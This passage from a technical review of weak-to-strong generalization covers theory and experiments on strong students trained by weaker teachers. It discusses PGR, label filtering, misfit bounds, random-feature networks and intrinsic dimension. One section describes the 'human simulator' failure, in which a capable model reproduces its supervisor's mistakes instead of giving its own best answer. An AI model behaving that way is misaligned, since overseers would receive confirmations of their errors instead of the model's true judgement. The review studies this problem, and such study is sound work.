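The student had the same pretrained features in all three cases, so differences in latent knowledge cannot explain the results. Although these features were useful, the student did little better than the teacher when it could also use them to represent the teacher's errors.

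Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. In the main case, the student learns the part of the weak labels that it can represent and discards the rest. Its reduction in squared error compared with the teacher is

gain = teacher's error that the student cannot represent − student's error when trained on correct labels

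In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This difference depends only on whether the larger part of the teachers' error lies outside what the student can represent.

The equation also shows why a larger student does not automatically gain more. If the larger student can represent everything a smaller one can and more, both terms on the right shrink or stay the same. It learns more of the teacher's errors but also more of the truth, and the gain grows only if the second effect is larger. This theory fits the agreement results only if larger pretrained models become better at representing the task without becoming equally good at representing a small model's mistakes.

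#### Tests with full fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models on language tasks with artificial errors. They started with correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a real teacher's accuracy. Depending on the version, they flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, on the prompts where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between versions even though every set of labels was equally accurate.

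The type of error also affected how students' performance changed during training. With a real teacher, students often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, a pattern that is easy to learn, students overfit much sooner. With random errors, students often improved throughout training. Burns and colleagues point out that random errors make weak supervision look good but are very unlike the errors human supervisors would make.

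In their most extreme test, they made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that said the answer was "correct" or "incorrect", according to the teacher's prediction, and then asking what the model thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 ± 0.003. A loss function that reinforces the student's own confident answers raised it only to 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

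Adding a sentence to the prompt removes none of the student's knowledge, so latent knowledge is not enough when the student can easily predict the teacher's answer. But this test is the worst case, because the student only had to repeat a word from the prompt. A model copying a human supervisor would have to work out what that person would say.

### Filtering the errors of real teachers

Researchers can also remove suspected errors from real weak labels. If copying the teacher's errors holds a student back, the same student should recover more of the performance gap when trained on the cleaner labels.

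In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems. Their teacher, Llama 3 8B Instruct, wrote ten solutions to each problem. The researchers kept a problem only if enough of the solutions reached the same answer, then trained Llama 3 70B on what remained. On GSM8K, filtering raised PGR from 0.07 to 0.99.

The change in accuracy was much smaller, from 75.2% to 80.3%. These figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 points between the teacher and the ceiling. On a test of 1,319 problems, the standard error of the student's accuracy alone corresponds to about 0.2 in PGR. For a DeepSeek pair, filtering raised the 67B student's PGR from 0.51 to 0.83. This result is more reliable because the pair's gap is about 27 points.

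Filtering changes which questions the student trains on, as well as the labels. On MATH, a harder set of problems, stricter filtering lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Students improved with moderate filtering but got worse as it became stricter, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the loss of hard and unusual problems. The newly trained student then answered the discarded problems, and adding its most consistent answers to the training set improved the results further.

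*Trust Functions* (2026) uses models' internal representations to decide which weak labels to trust. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, models trained on the filtered labels did as well as models trained on correct labels, and sometimes better.

Other filters have been less successful. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. EleutherAI dropped the 10% of labels that disagreed most with a probe on the student's activations, and the results were worse than with ordinary weak-to-strong training. A filter helps only if removing wrong labels does more good than losing useful examples does harm, so a failed filter does not show that copying the teacher's errors was harmless. The copying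 explanation predicts that filtering would make the benefit of student size disappear, but none of these studies tested this.

### Shared mistakes and complementary knowledge

A teacher can also help by being right where its student is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses this to explain why students gained more from weak labels when κ, its measure of shared mistakes, was lower.

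The correlation between κ and the student's gain was −0.85. Much of this relationship came from differences in accuracy, because a student that starts far behind its teacher on a task tends both to differ from it and to have more to gain. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35. Similarity then accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% before.

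Across the study's 180 training runs, students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% after, compared with 79.2% for teachers and 86.3% for ceiling models. The corresponding PGR of about 0.46 is the sum of a head start of −0.58, which is negative because students began behind their teachers, and a contribution of 1.04 from training on the weak labels. These students needed the weak labels to overtake their teachers, unlike the 14B mathematics student, which began far ahead of its teacher.

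The study divided the test questions into four groups, by whether the teacher and the ceiling model each answered correctly, to separate elicitation from complementary knowledge. It also reports 89.2% accuracy for a higher ceiling that combines the two models' knowledge. If 89.2% is the share of questions that at least one of the two models answered correctly, the four groups have roughly the following sizes.

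| Teacher | Ceiling model | Share of questions | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right | Right | 76% | – |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | – |

The study attributes the student's correct answers to elicitation on questions that the ceiling model got right and the teacher got wrong, and to complementary knowledge on questions where the reverse was true. Multiplying each group's share of the questions by the student's accuracy on that group gives about 7 percentage points of student accuracy from elicitation and 1 from complementary knowledge.

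Complementary knowledge also cannot explain how a student beats its teacher. The teacher already answers every question in that group correctly, so the student can at best match it there. The teacher's knowledge can still improve the student over its own starting point or help it outperform the ceiling model.

Even the 1-point estimate may be too high. If two ceiling models were fine-tuned with different random seeds, one would be right and the other wrong on some difficult questions. A second ceiling model would show how many of the student's correct answers in this group reflect ordinary variation between runs. The elicitation figure has a similar problem, because students may have answered some of those questions correctly before training.

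Students also copied some of the teacher's errors. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model (the same pretrained model trained on correct labels) got right, students gave the wrong answer about 28% of the time. They were trained with the loss that favours their own confident answers, which Burns and colleagues found reduces the copying of errors, so ordinary fine-tuning might have led to more copying.

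The study's three students were too close in size to reveal a size trend. A separate analysis of 130 language models on two benchmarks grouped the models by accuracy and compared those from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If teachers and students also became more alike as both improved, there would be less room for weak-to-strong gains. But the analysis compared models of about the same capability, so it does not show what happens when the student grows and the teacher stays the same.

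### Imitation of human supervisors

Because models learn from human text, future students may predict a human supervisor's mistakes far better than current students predict the mistakes of a small model. Burns and colleagues warn that such a student might answer as its supervisor would, instead of giving its own best answer. Alignment theorists call this failure the human simulator.

PGR could then stop rising with student size, or start to fall. Suppose a supervisor is right 60% of the time, and one student reaches 75% with a ceiling of 90%, for a PGR of 0.50. A larger student has a ceiling of 95% but predicts the supervisor's labels so well that it keeps 98% of the correct answers and disagrees with only 20% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is about 67% and its PGR about 0.19, both lower than the smaller student's despite the higher ceiling.

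Human supervision need not turn out this badly. When several people label similar examples, mistakes peculiar to one person partly cancel out, much like random errors. Mistakes that most people share would not cancel out, and a model trained on human text may predict them especially well. The same problem could arise when the teacher is a language model, if future pretraining data contain enough of a small model's output for the student to learn to predict its mistakes.

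In some recent results, large students did no better than their teachers, or did worse. This happened with GPT-2-XL after long training on weak labels, and with the 14B mathematics student that copied its 0.5B teacher's solutions. Shi and colleagues' 70B Llama student, trained on unfiltered labels, finished less than half a point above its 8B teacher.

These cases do not overturn the 2023 finding that larger students copy fewer errors, because a student with accuracy near the teacher's may be repeating the teacher's mistakes or making different ones. Size alone does not explain the Llama result either, since the 67B DeepSeek student, which is almost as large as the Llama student, recovered about half of its gap without filtering. To challenge the 2023 finding directly, researchers would have to measure how often students of several sizes agree with the teacher's errors, and no later study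 appears to have done so.

Such a comparison would be most informative with human teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models, to check whether the results resemble those with small language models as teachers. Using student models of several sizes would also show whether larger ones agree with the children's mistakes less often, as they did with model teachers, or more often because they are better at predicting what a child would say.

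## Students that start without pretrained knowledge

If the size explanation is right, a large network with no pretraining should be able to beat the smaller network that teaches it. Medvedev and colleagues proved that it can in random feature networks, and other researchers have proved the same for a simple image classifier. In both cases the student's way of learning suits the task, so it can learn the truth before it learns the teacher's errors. That may not be the case for language tasks. When Lu and Liu trained language models from scratch only on a smaller model's predictions, the students predicted text about as well as their teachers, but no better.

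### A narrow teacher and a wide student

A random feature network computes

f(x) = w₁σ(u₁ · x) + … + w_Mσ(u_M · x)

where x is the input and σ is a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The inner weights u keep their random values, so training the outer weights w only changes how the network combines M ready-made features.

Medvedev and colleagues analyse an experiment in which the teacher has few features and learns from correct labels until its error is as low as those features allow. The student has many more features, starts with all its outer weights at zero, and learns only from the teacher's outputs. To simplify the mathematics, they give the student infinitely many features and unlimited examples. They measure mean squared error, scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

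The student can represent anything the teacher can, so with enough training it becomes an exact copy. It can beat the teacher only by stopping early. To see why this helps, split the teacher's function into independent patterns e₁, e₂ and so on. After training for time t, the student is

f_t = Σ (1 − e^(−λ_k t)) × c_k × e_k

where c_k is the amount of pattern k in the teacher's function and λ_k is the speed at which the student learns that pattern. Suppose the truth contains only patterns with a speed of 1, and the teacher has mixed in irrelevant patterns with a speed of 0.01. At t = 5 the student has absorbed 99% of each true pattern in the teacher's function and 5% of each irrelevant one. By t = 500 it has absorbed at least 99% of everything, errors included.

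The irrelevant patterns appear because the teacher has too few features. Each random feature mixes useful and useless patterns. A very wide network can combine its features so that only the useful part remains, but a narrow network has too few to do this.

Early stopping cannot recover the part of the target that the teacher failed to learn. Suppose the target is a single pattern and the teacher is a best fit with an error of 0.1. The teacher then reproduces 90% of the pattern. The missing tenth contributes 0.1², or 0.01, to the error, and irrelevant patterns contribute the other 0.09. A student that filters out every irrelevant pattern therefore still has an error of 0.01, the square of its teacher's.

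All of this depends on a match between student and task. The proof requires the target function to consist entirely of patterns that the student learns fastest, and the filtering works best when the student learns all other patterns much more slowly. The match comes from the network's design and the distribution of its inputs rather than from pretraining, and Medvedev and colleagues choose targets that fit.

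### How large the gain can be

For linear networks, where σ(z) = z, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error L_ST can be as small as the square of the teacher's error L_TE:

L_ST = Õ(L_TE²)

Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. In this case the truth depends on a few input coordinates that vary a lot, while the many irrelevant coordinates vary much less.

For ReLU networks the inputs lie on a sphere, and the truth is an even polynomial, possibly with a linear function added. The proof first shows that the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by a factor of about 1/√M_TE, where M_TE is the number of units in the teacher. Expressing this as a power of the teacher's error requires a limit on how fast that error falls as the teacher grows. Medvedev and colleagues obtain the limit from the Gaussian Universality Ansatz, an assumption that replacing the network's features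 with Gaussian variables of matching variance would not change its expected error. Numerical experiments support the ansatz in several settings, but nobody has proved it for this one. With more than 200 input dimensions, it implies that the teacher's error falls no faster than about 1/M_TE^1.02, which gives

L_ST = Õ(L_TE^1.49)

The table shows what the two exponents imply if we ignore the hidden factors and assume that the ceiling model's error is close to zero.

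| Teacher's error | Student's error, ReLU | PGR, ReLU | Student's error, linear | PGR, linear |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

The hidden factors can be large. In one version of the linear theorem, where the teacher's error does not vanish as the networks grow, the student's error L_ST is at most 100 × L_TE², where L_TE is the teacher's error. This bound guarantees an improvement only when the teacher's error is below 0.01. The ReLU theorem also requires a teacher with on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, units for a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 dimensions.

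Simulations gave much better results than these guarantees. The student's error was about 1.18 × L_TE^1.85 with 32 input dimensions, a linear target, teachers of 16 to 256 units and a ReLU student of 16,384 units. However, Medvedev and colleagues stopped training each student when its true error was lowest, and finding that point requires correct labels.

A student can do little better than square its teacher's error, because L_ST is provably at least ¾ × L_TE². The exact bound is slightly stricter. A teacher with an error of 0.5 cannot produce a student with an error below 0.19, and a teacher with an error of 0.9 cannot produce one below 0.65. Even with a perfect ceiling model, PGR could not exceed 0.62 in the first case or 0.28 in the second. A chain of students, each teaching the next, has a similar lower bound of ¼ × L_TE².

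This limit also applies to a student with pretrained features if the weights on top of them start at zero, but not to a student that starts from pretrained answers. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a Chinese speaker learning to pronounce coworkers' names from a teacher who speaks no Chinese. The student may be arbitrarily better than the teacher because it was already better before the lessons began. Bao and colleagues' 14B mathematics student was in a similar position, since it began far ahead of its 0.5B teacher. Pretraining can thus supply useful features or a good starting point, but in this theory only a good starting point allows a very poor teacher to have an excellent student.

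### A better teacher or a wider student

PGR rises down the columns of the table because the teacher improves; the student is infinitely wide in every row. PGR also rose with teacher size in OpenAI's language experiments, and the theorems are closer to that result than to the rise in PGR with student size.

Holding the teacher fixed and widening the student would give a different curve. At first, extra features should help the student separate true patterns from irrelevant ones. Once the student separates them well, its error settles at the value for an infinitely wide network, which depends on the teacher and the stopping time. The ceiling model's error also settles, so PGR levels off. Medvedev and colleagues show that their results carry over to finite students that are wide enough, but they do not derive how the student's error approaches its limit as width grows.

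Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, do analyse a growing student. They start from an inequality of the form

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

where misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The remainder ε is zero when the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have led to it. Averaging helps because teachers trained on different samples make partly different errors. Suppose the average teacher has an error of 0.04, and individual teachers scatter around it enough to add another 0.06. A student that learns from one of them but predicts like the average has an error of 0.04 instead of 0.10, and its misfit of 0.06 is exactly its gain.

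To show how student size could bring this about, Xu and colleagues use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. The student has random features, and there are fewer weak labels than input dimensions. As the student widens, ε vanishes and the gain approaches

B × (1 − γ)

where B measures the scatter among teachers and γ is the number of labels per input dimension. With half as many labels as dimensions, the student removes half of the scatter. With nine labels for every ten dimensions, it removes only a tenth. Xu and colleagues call this limit the minimum gain. Making the student larger ensures that it beats its teacher, but it does not keep increasing the margin.

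The example is also a poor model of a useful teacher. It assumes that the consistent part of the teacher's weights stays the same size as the number of dimensions grows, so that part's contribution to the predictions shrinks to zero. Only random variation is left. The student outperforms the teacher by reproducing less of that variation, and a model that always predicted zero would outperform both.

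The experiments in the same paper use pretrained models, so they cannot isolate the effect of size, but they do compare students of different sizes trained by the same teacher. With ordinary training on the HH-RLHF helpfulness judgements, a 1.8B Qwen teacher produced a 7B student with 68.5% accuracy and a 14B student with 66.0%. In the GPT-2 family, accuracy instead rose with size, from 66.2% for GPT-2-Medium to 67.7% for GPT-2-Large. Both trends also appeared in the harmlessness data, with smaller differences. These figures cannot be converted to PGR without the ceilings.

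### A student that learns what its teacher cannot represent

In random feature networks, the student improves by discarding part of what the teacher computes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes another student without pretraining, which acquires something its teacher never had.

The inputs imitate images made of three patches. Two patches carry signals related to the label, and one carries random noise. Some signals are easy, meaning a linear model can detect them. The hard signals can appear with either a positive or a negative sign for the same label, so their effects cancel out in a linear model. In the paper's analogy, a dog's face might be an easy signal and its tail a hard one. Some examples contain only easy signals, some only hard ones, and some both.

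The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results. It correctly labels almost every example that contains an easy signal, but only half of the rest. The student is a two-layer ReLU network that starts from small random weights and, unlike a random feature network, learns its own features. If the easy signal is a dog's face, for example, the teacher labels images that show both face and tail correctly because of the face. The student can learn from those labels what a tail looks like, and then recognise dogs from the tail alone.

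In one simulation, 40% of examples had only easy signals, 30% had both kinds and 30% had only hard signals. The teacher should therefore be right about 85% of the time, and its measured accuracy was 85.1%. It correctly labelled about three in four of the examples with a hard signal, enough for the student to learn which label goes with that signal.

The result depended on the number of weak labels. With 75, the student memorised them and did about as well as its teacher. With 2,000, it fit the training labels, including the wrong ones, but was more accurate than the teacher on new examples. With 20,000, its accuracy was almost perfect early in training, then declined as it began to fit the teacher's errors. Early stopping is therefore not always necessary. Medvedev and colleagues need it because their student has unlimited data, and a student that fits all of it copies the teacher everywhere.

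Oh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in images of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to create easy and hard signals. A small fully connected network then taught a larger convolutional one to tell odd digits from even.

| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Difference, in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
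| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts. But each figure is an average of five runs, and in some rows the student's accuracy varied between runs by more than the gain. Only the gain with 1,000 labels is clearly above zero.

The theory does not predict that a larger student gains more. The student needs enough filters for some to respond to the positive form of each hard signal and others to the negative form, and the required number grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Once the student has enough filters, their number does not appear in the bounds on test error. The student's advantage comes from being nonlinear, while its teacher is linear. A small language model and a large one from the same family do not differ in this way, although the larger one may be able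 to detect features that the smaller one cannot.

### Language models trained from scratch

Lu and Liu's pretraining experiments come closest to testing these ideas on language, because their students start with random weights. In the main experiments, the students learned from both real text and the teacher. The table shows how adding a 0.7B teacher changed the results of three larger students, compared with training on text alone. Every model was trained on 50 billion tokens.

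| Student | Text from the training corpus | Text from other sources | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7B | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 3.8B | −1.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8.0B | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |

A minus sign means the teacher made the student worse. On text from the training corpus, the harm grew with the student's size. The 8.0B student also did worse on this text with a 1.7B teacher (by 1.9%) and a 3.8B teacher (by 0.6%), although both teachers improved its predictions of other text and its benchmark scores. Even the lightest weight Lu and Liu gave the teacher's predictions harmed the 8.0B student on the training corpus.

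An appendix describes an experiment that more closely matches weak-to-strong generalization, in which a 1.7B student learned only from its teacher's next-token probabilities. The same student trained on real text reached a perplexity of 12.17 (lower is better), which serves as the performance ceiling. The student perplexities below are calculated from the percentage changes that Lu and Liu report.

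| Text read by the 0.7B teacher | Teacher's perplexity | Student's perplexity | PGR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 billion tokens | 21.2 | 20.5 | 0.08 |
| 30 billion tokens | 16.3 | 16.0 | 0.06 |
| 50 billion tokens | 14.9 | 14.8 | 0.03 |
| 100 billion tokens | 13.7 | 13.8 | −0.12 |

The student had more than twice as many parameters as its teacher and recovered almost none of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. PGR also fell as the teacher improved, whereas it rises in random feature networks. Benchmark scores are slightly more consistent with a gain. With the teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, the student averaged roughly 38.8%, compared with 38.1% for the teacher and 40.1% for the ceiling. But two 3.8B models with identical training budgets and different random seeds also differed by 0.7 points, so the student's advantage over its teacher could be chance.

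The experiment shows that extra parameters alone were not enough under ordinary pretraining conditions, but it does not rule out the size explanation for language models. Lu and Liu did not look for a stopping point at which the student had learned the teacher's knowledge but not its errors, and 50 billion tokens of detailed probabilities give a student ample opportunity to copy the teacher.

Lu and Liu argue that the benefits of mixing a teacher's predictions with real text don't come from regularization. Label smoothing, a standard regularizer that discourages overconfidence, should help most on tokens that are easy to predict, but they found that teachers helped most on difficult ones. This counts against label smoothing as the explanation, though early stopping, another form of regularization, may not follow the same pattern.

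They also found large gains on tokens where the teacher ranked the correct answer among its top ten and the model trained on text alone did not. On tokens where the text-only model succeeded and the teacher failed, the student did much worse than the text-only model. They conclude that the teacher supplies new information. Part of this contrast would appear without a teacher, because almost any second model will do better than the first on tokens selected because the first failed on them, and worse on tokens selected because it succeeded. Training a second text-only model with a different seed would show how large that part is.

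### The dispute over whether pretraining is necessary

Yao et al. call pretraining essential for weak-to-strong generalization, and their theorem on single-index models shows that a student without pretraining fails even when it learns from correct labels. Medvedev et al. and Oh et al. prove that students without pretraining can succeed. These results can all be correct because they concern different tasks and ways of learning.

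| | Medvedev and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the student must learn | Patterns it learns fastest | Signals to which some of its random filters already respond | A function with no linear or quadratic trend |
| Student's advantage over the teacher | More random features | A nonlinear network | A better starting direction |
| What training changes | Outer weights only | The filters themselves | A single direction |
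| Number of labels | Unlimited | Varies | Proportional to the number of input dimensions |
| Result without pretraining | Beats the teacher if it stops early | Beats the teacher with suitable amounts of data and training | Makes almost no progress |

The starting point matters much more in the single-index model, where the student must find a single direction, than when training adjusts only the outer weights. In the second case the squared error is convex, so gradient descent is guaranteed to make progress from any starting point, which isn't true of the single-index model.

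The two results apply to tasks that barely overlap. The ReLU theorem does not cover z³ − 3z, one of the example functions Yao and colleagues use, because the ReLU networks that Medvedev and colleagues study can produce only a linear function plus an even one, at any width. Yao and colleagues prove that an untrained student fails under assumptions that exclude tasks with a visible linear trend.

#### The reply of Yao and colleagues

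In an appendix, Yao and colleagues respond to the results on untrained students, including Moniri and Hassani's work on ridge regression. They accept the proofs and attribute the gains to the student's capacity, its architecture or the way it trains. They argue that these results show that weak-to-strong generalization is statistically possible without pretraining, while their own work explains why it happens reliably in large language models. They list the bias-variance paper, which four of them wrote, among the results that need no pretraining.

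This reply shows that the two sets of results are consistent, but it also weakens the original claim. The appendix calls pretraining a "decisive catalyst" that makes the effect reliable, and a factor can make an effect reliable without being necessary for it. The paper's conclusion that pretraining is "fundamentally necessary" therefore needs the appendix's qualification about language models.

The appendix also argues, less convincingly, that many earlier theories depend on pretraining without studying it directly. Several proofs assume, for example, that the student's features are rich enough to express the true function, and Yao and colleagues reason that only pretraining could provide such features. But an assumption used in a proof may not be needed for the result, and Xu and colleagues derive their inequality without this one. Pretraining is also not the only way to satisfy the assumption,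 since a wide enough network of random features can express the targets that Medvedev and colleagues study.

The stronger argument for Yao and colleagues comes from their checkpoint experiments, in which students from early in pretraining failed to beat their teacher. Pythia's first checkpoint is a network with random weights. If the researchers froze it and trained only a linear layer on top, as the main text describes, this student was itself a random feature network, with a transformer in place of the single random layer. It failed despite having far more parameters than its teacher. This isn't quite a fair test of the size explanation, because the teacher was pretrained and the student was not, whereas in the theory both draw their features from the same random distribution and differ only in number. But the result does suggest that the order in which a random transformer learns patterns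 poorly matches human judgements of helpfulness, at least with 4,000 labels.

#### What "necessary" can mean

Pretraining is not strictly necessary for a student to beat its teacher, since there are several examples of students doing so without it.

Pretrained knowledge can be necessary for a particular task, given a certain number of labels and training method. The single-index theorem proves this for one artificial family of tasks. For language models, the claim is well supported empirically, but the direct evidence covers only two preference tasks, two model families and a few thousand weak labels. The claim might not hold with many more labels, or for a student whose architecture happened to favour the right patterns.

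Even if a language model needs some pretraining before it can beat its teacher at all, additional parameters might be the main reason why larger students gain more beyond that point. The theories of untrained students do not settle this. Each requires a large enough student, but none of their main results shows PGR continuing to rise as the student grows under a fixed teacher.

An untrained student needs some factor that favors learning the truth over its teacher's version of it. In random feature networks, that factor is the order in which the student learns patterns. In the image classifier, it is the presence of easy and hard signals in the same picture. Lu and Liu's students, trained only on a smaller model's predictions, apparently had no comparable factor, and 50 billion tokens of those predictions did not provide one.

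## Mathematical accounts of what pretrained features contribute

In a second group of theories, the student favours the truth over the teacher's errors because pretraining gave it features that suit the task. These theories give good reasons to expect such a student to beat its teacher, but weaker reasons to expect larger students to recover more of the gap. Better features usually raise the ceiling as well as the student's accuracy, and none of the theories proves that PGR keeps rising with size.

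### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, divide a model into a representation, which it acquires in pretraining, and a simple function on top, which it learns in fine-tuning. Using mean squared error, they prove a simpler form of the inequality that Xu and colleagues start from, with no remainder term:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

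The misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The misfit can be computed without correct labels, so the inequality guarantees a minimum improvement over the teacher even when nobody can measure the student's error.

The proof is geometric. It represents each possible model as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between their predictions. The models that the student could become, given its features, fill a region of this space. Training on weak labels moves the student to the point in that region nearest the teacher.

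The teacher, the student and the truth form a triangle, and the angle at the student is at least 90°. If it were smaller, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher, which is impossible because the student is already at the nearest point. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is therefore at least the student's error plus the misfit, which are the squared lengths of the other two sides.

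This argument works only if the small step stays inside the region, which requires convexity and realizability. Convexity means that averaging the predictions of any two models in the region gives another model in the region. Linear heads on frozen features are convex in this sense, but full fine-tuning generally is not. Realizability means that some function of the student's features gives exactly the right answers, so the truth lies in the region. The theorem makes no assumptions about the teacher, but it also assumes unlimited weak labels and a student that fits them as closely as its features allow.

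Under realizability the ceiling model has no error, so PGR is at least the misfit divided by the teacher's error, or 0.40 in the example. Unlike students with random features, this student needs no early stopping, because its features cannot express all of the teacher's errors. If its features could express them all, the student would copy the teacher exactly, the misfit would be zero, and the inequality would guarantee no improvement over the teacher.

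### Features that cannot express the truth

A student's predictions may differ from its teacher's because the teacher has learned something that the student's features cannot express. The misfit then includes correct information that the student fails to capture, as well as errors that it corrects. Charikar and colleagues show that the inequality still holds approximately, with an added term of order √ε, where ε is the lowest error that the student's features allow. Limited weak labels add further terms, which shrink as the number of labels grows.

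Because of the square root, even a small ε can greatly weaken the guarantee. With a teacher error of 0.10, a misfit of 0.04 and an ε of 0.001, the extra terms in the proof add up to 0.04. They raise the limit on the student's error from 0.06 to 0.10, which equals the teacher's error. For a linear head, the same geometry gives a tighter limit of about 0.073.

Linear heads also have an exact formula, which shows what happens to PGR as the student grows. Let R be the part of the teacher's error that the student's features can express, and that the student therefore reproduces. Then

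student's error = ε + R

PGR = 1 − R / (teacher's error − ε)

This rewrites Li and Cai's equation, in which a more expressive student learns more of the truth (a lower ε) but also more of the teacher's errors (a higher R). For PGR to grow, the gap between teacher and ceiling must grow proportionally faster than R. The hypothetical students below all learn from a teacher with an error of 0.10.

| Student | Ceiling model's error (ε) | Reproduced error (R) | Student's error | PGR |
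|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Large, learns few extra errors | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Large, learns more extra errors | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

Both large students are more accurate than the small one, but only one has a higher PGR. A larger student could avoid this trade-off if its features replaced a smaller student's features instead of adding to them, since R could then fall. Charikar and colleagues do not derive how features change with size.

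#### Tests of the inequality

In simulations, Charikar and colleagues pretrained a two-layer teacher and an eight-layer student on 10 related tasks with 2,000 examples each. They then fine-tuned linear heads on 100 new tasks, and the student's gain almost exactly equaled the misfit.

The match was looser on real data. Small transformers taught MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules, to predict chemical properties. On a dataset of fat solubility, the largest teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90, but the student's error was 1.07. On a dataset of water solubility, the same subtraction gave a limit of −0.89, which is impossible because an error cannot be negative, and the student's error was 1.39. Choosing the teacher with the lowest error minus misfit still identified the best one on two of the three datasets.

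In another simulation, Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from 20,000 examples to 1,250 and kept the same two networks. The two-layer network now learned the better representation, and the eight-layer student did worse than its teacher, by about the amount of the misfit. The larger network was stronger only when it had enough pretraining data, so they argue that a model's strength should be judged by the quality of its representation, not by its expressive power alone.

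### Overlap between the two sets of features

*Discrepancies are Virtue* explains a different kind of gain, possible even when both models' features are good enough for the task. The teacher's errors then come mainly from training on a limited number of noisy labels. Its variance, as in Xu and colleagues' analysis, is how much teachers trained on different samples differ from one another.

The theory describes each model by its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent feature directions it needs to represent the task. For example, a student might recognise a car's make from the logo, which takes few dimensions, while a teacher might use the shape of the body, which takes many. The errors the teacher makes by using body shape are almost unrelated to the logo, so they act as random noise in the student's training and average out.

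Let the student's dimension be d_s, the teacher's d_w and the overlap between their feature spaces d_o. If n noisy labels train the teacher and N weak labels train the student, the student's variance is

σ² / (n − d_w − 1) × [d_o + (d_s / N) × (d_w − d_o)]

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the original labels. The student inherits the teacher's variance in full where the two feature spaces overlap. Elsewhere, the variance shrinks by a factor of d_s/N.

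Suppose a teacher with 200 dimensions learns from 1,000 labels with a noise variance of 1, a student with 50 dimensions learns from 5,000 weak labels, and the overlap is 20. The student's d_s/N is 0.01, so it removes 99% of the variance outside the overlap. The teacher's variance is 200/1,000, or 0.200, and the student's is (20 + 0.01 × 180)/799, or 0.027. The ceiling model learns from all 6,000 examples with correct (though still noisy) labels and has a variance of 50/6,000, or 0.008. PGR is therefore 0.90, ignoring errors from the features themselves. Doubling the number of weak labels would lower the student's variance only to 0.026, because nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the overlap.

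#### Intrinsic dimension and model size

The paper cites a finding by Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021) that stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer dimensions in fine-tuning. If so, d_s should fall as students grow. The table applies the formula to the same teacher and 5,000 weak labels, first with an overlap that shrinks with the student's dimension and then with an overlap fixed at 20.

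| Student's dimension | PGR, overlap at 40% of student's dimension | PGR, overlap fixed at 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

When the student's intrinsic dimension falls, PGR rises if the overlap between student and teacher features also shrinks. If the overlap stays fixed, PGR falls slightly, because a lower dimension helps the ceiling model more than the student. A smaller intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't by itself explain the growth in PGR on OpenAI's language tasks. Larger students would also have to share fewer feature directions with a given teacher.

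The paper measures the intrinsic dimension of five language models on movie-review sentiment. Intrinsic dimension here is the smallest number of trainable parameters needed to reach 90% of the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT-Tiny | 4.4 million | 7,000 |
| BERT-Mini | 11.2 million | 8,500 |
| BERT-Small | 28.8 million | 8,000 |
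| BERT-Medium | 41.4 million | 4,000 |
| Electra | 109.5 million | 700 |

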